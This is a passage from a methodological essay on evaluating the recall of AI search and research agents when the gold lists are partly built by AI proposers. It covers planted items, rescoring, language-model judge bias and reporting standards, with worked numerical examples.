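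Builders can compare the newcomer with one proposer by grading both on the list from the other two proposers, where both score 76%. They can compare two of the proposers by grading both on only what the third one found, where both score 81%. These comparisons are fair, but the shorter lists inflate recall more.

### Planting known items

In a closed collection, builders can write the correct items themselves and mix them with other documents. If nothing else in the collection qualifies, they know the whole true set and the covariance is zero. Sun and colleagues used a language model to write groups of 4 to 10 related documents, with the facts needed for an answer spread across each group. These groups are used for the 20 questions that require every relevant document. *SPECTRA* (2026) describes how to generate entire synthetic collections with known relevant documents and a controlled set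 of distractors.

Planted lists can still be incomplete. Sun and colleagues expect that, among 500,000 generated documents, some will contain relevant information by coincidence.

Agents may also be able to recognise the planted documents. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) found that someone who knew which documents were planted could predict the broad category of the correct label 73% of the time just by counting them, compared with 54% for always guessing the most common category. The paper removed this clue by planting the same number of documents every time, and also made the planted documents harder to recognise.

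The score also depends on which items are planted. If builders plant ten easy and ten hard semiconductor companies, the typical agent finds 11 of the 20, or 55%. If they plant only easy ones, it finds 90%. Its recall on the real companies is 62%, but builders could calculate that from the planted results only if they knew the real mix of easy and hard companies. *SPECTRA* therefore offers guidance on combining synthetic collections with human-judged benchmarks. On the open web, planting would mean publishing pages about invented companies, so the method mainly suits closed collections.

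### Checking new finds and rescoring everyone

Builders can check every plausible item that a graded agent returns but the list lacks, add the correct ones, and rescore all the agents. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) describes this process for LiveDRBench. Twenty of its questions, on subjects such as films or the Olympics, ask for every item that meets some criteria and have 8 to 30 answers each. Scripts first collected the answers from the web. The researchers then reviewed the AI systems' responses by hand, added any valid missing answers, and graded the systems against the expanded lists. On these 20 questions, OpenAI's Deep Research had the highest recall of three research agents, at 53%.

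Within a single question, rescoring makes comparisons between the checked agents exactly right. Let U be the final list, containing every correct item that the original sources or the graded agents found. Since all of an agent's correct finds are in U:

measured recall = |A ∩ T| / |U| = true recall × |T| / |U|

The factor |T| / |U| is the same for every agent, so the ratio between two agents' recall scores is correct. Each agent's precision is also correct. But measured recall is too high unless U contains the whole true set, because nobody checks the items that every source and every agent missed.

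On the 62-company list from one typical proposer, another typical agent scores 81% and the even agent 65%, although their true recall is 62% and 65%. After people add both agents' correct finds, the list has 91 companies and the scores are 68% and 72%. The even agent now correctly ranks higher, and both scores are within 7 points of true recall, whereas the typical agent's original score was 19 points too high. If both graded agents are typical, however, the list grows only to 79 companies and each scores 78%. Their scores are comparable, but the list is still missing 21 companies.

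Systems' averages over many questions can still change order as the list grows, because the factor differs between questions. Nelson and colleagues tested this by adding 11 search systems to a pool in 500 random orders on each of four datasets. When ranked by nDCG, no systems swapped places on two of the datasets, and only pairs with almost identical scores did on the other two. The amount of judging was manageable because systems often returned the same documents. When the team compared 62 search configurations for a financial news service, it could reuse 65% to 80% of its judgments.

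Nelson and colleagues used a language model as the judge, which makes rescoring cheaper but can introduce another bias. Balog and colleagues tested language-model judges on rankings sorted perfectly by human relevance labels and on rankings produced by language models. On one TREC dataset, the perfect ranking scored 0.89 with human labels, and the best language-model ranking scored 0.75. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the perfect ranking scored 0.86 and the language-model ranking scored 0.95. That judge is now old, but a newer one with a similar bias could reject the unusual items that rescoring is meant to recover.

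Frequent rescoring also makes a leaderboard harder to follow. Sun and colleagues therefore grade all submissions to a release against the same fixed list and save corrections for the next one. Their procedure for correcting lists favours the existing entries. The original list stands if any of three judgments by a language model agrees with it, so a missing document can be added only if all three disagree, much as a company needs every vote from a panel that must be unanimous.

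Rescoring can remove wrong entries as well as add missing ones. In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, rescoring raised the share of questions for which the answer contained the entire gold list from 35% to 55% for a system that first retrieved relevant documents, and from 28% to 50% for one that read the whole collection. Adding items to a gold list can't raise that share, so most of the rise probably came from removing wrong or debatable entries, though small changes in how the researchers ran the systems may have contributed. The researchers ignored debatable items in both the gold list and the answers, so returning one didn't affect a system's score.

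### What builders should publish

These remedies usually leave some dependence, and a single recall figure gives readers no way to judge how much. A reasonable reporting standard would have four parts:

- For each item, record which source first proposed it and which others found it independently, because a hold-out test needs both. The record should include the model version, the search tool and the date.
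- Publish recall separately for human-found and AI-found items, with the number of items in each group.
- Publish each contributor's hold-out score beside its ordinary score.
- Call the result "recall relative to the list".

*A Symbolic-Neural Framework for Context-Aware Evidence Extraction from Mobile SQLite Databases* already does part of this. It records the database, table and column that each drafted gold entry came from. The paper also explains that its recall figures exclude any entry in a row that an earlier step discarded. To allow for this, it multiplies the reported recall by the minimum share of entries that step had to keep, which gives a lower bound on recall for the whole process. If the step keeps at least 95% and reported recall is 90%, recall for the whole process is at least 85.5%. Builders of open-web lists usually can't give such a bound, because they don't know what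 share of the true set their proposers found.

The wording of the result matters for the same reason. *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya, 2025) proposes replacing recall with a measure that doesn't require the total number of relevant documents. Builders who keep recall can at least name the list it was measured against. Jeong similarly describes *Ko-WideSearch* as verified by an automated pipeline with a native-speaker spot-check, not as externally annotated.

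### Reading the gap between human-found and AI-found items

Suppose a gold list has 100 items. People found 40 of them before seeing any AI proposals, and AI systems then added the other 60. An agent finds 51 of the AI-found items (85%) and 22 of the human-found items (55%), so its recall on the full list is 73%.

With this many items, chance alone is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 12 to 48 points). The agent does better on the items that AI supplied, so its overall score depends on their share of the list. If AI had supplied 90 of the 100 items, the same success rates would have given an overall score of 82%.

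The gap doesn't show that the agent's true recall is 55%. True recall could be lower if people looked mainly for famous items, or higher if they deliberately searched for obscure ones. The gap also doesn't show how many items are missing. If 50 more exist and the agent finds 55% of them, its true recall is 67%. If it finds only 20%, its true recall is 55%.

Mistakes in the list could also produce part of the gap. If ten of the human-found items are wrong and the agent returned none of them, it found 22 of the 30 correct ones, or 73%. Builders should check human-found items as carefully as AI-found ones before comparing the two scores.

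The gap alone also doesn't show whether it arises because the agent shares a search engine with the AI proposers or because the human-found items are harder for everyone. Grading an agent that uses a different search method would help distinguish these explanations. If its score drops by a similar amount on the human-found items, those items are probably harder in general. Recall can be too high in both cases, but a shared search engine is more likely to put agents in the wrong order.

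The size of the gap also depends on what "human-found" means. In the semiconductor example with the even human seed, the typical agent's score on human-found companies falls from 62% to 31% if the term covers only companies the AI proposer missed. Those companies are mostly hard ones by construction, so a low score is expected.

Recall can be inflated even when an agent scores higher on the human-found companies than on the AI additions. With the skewed human seed, which consists mostly of easy companies, the typical agent scores 83% on the human-found companies and 76% on the AI additions, but its true recall is 62%.
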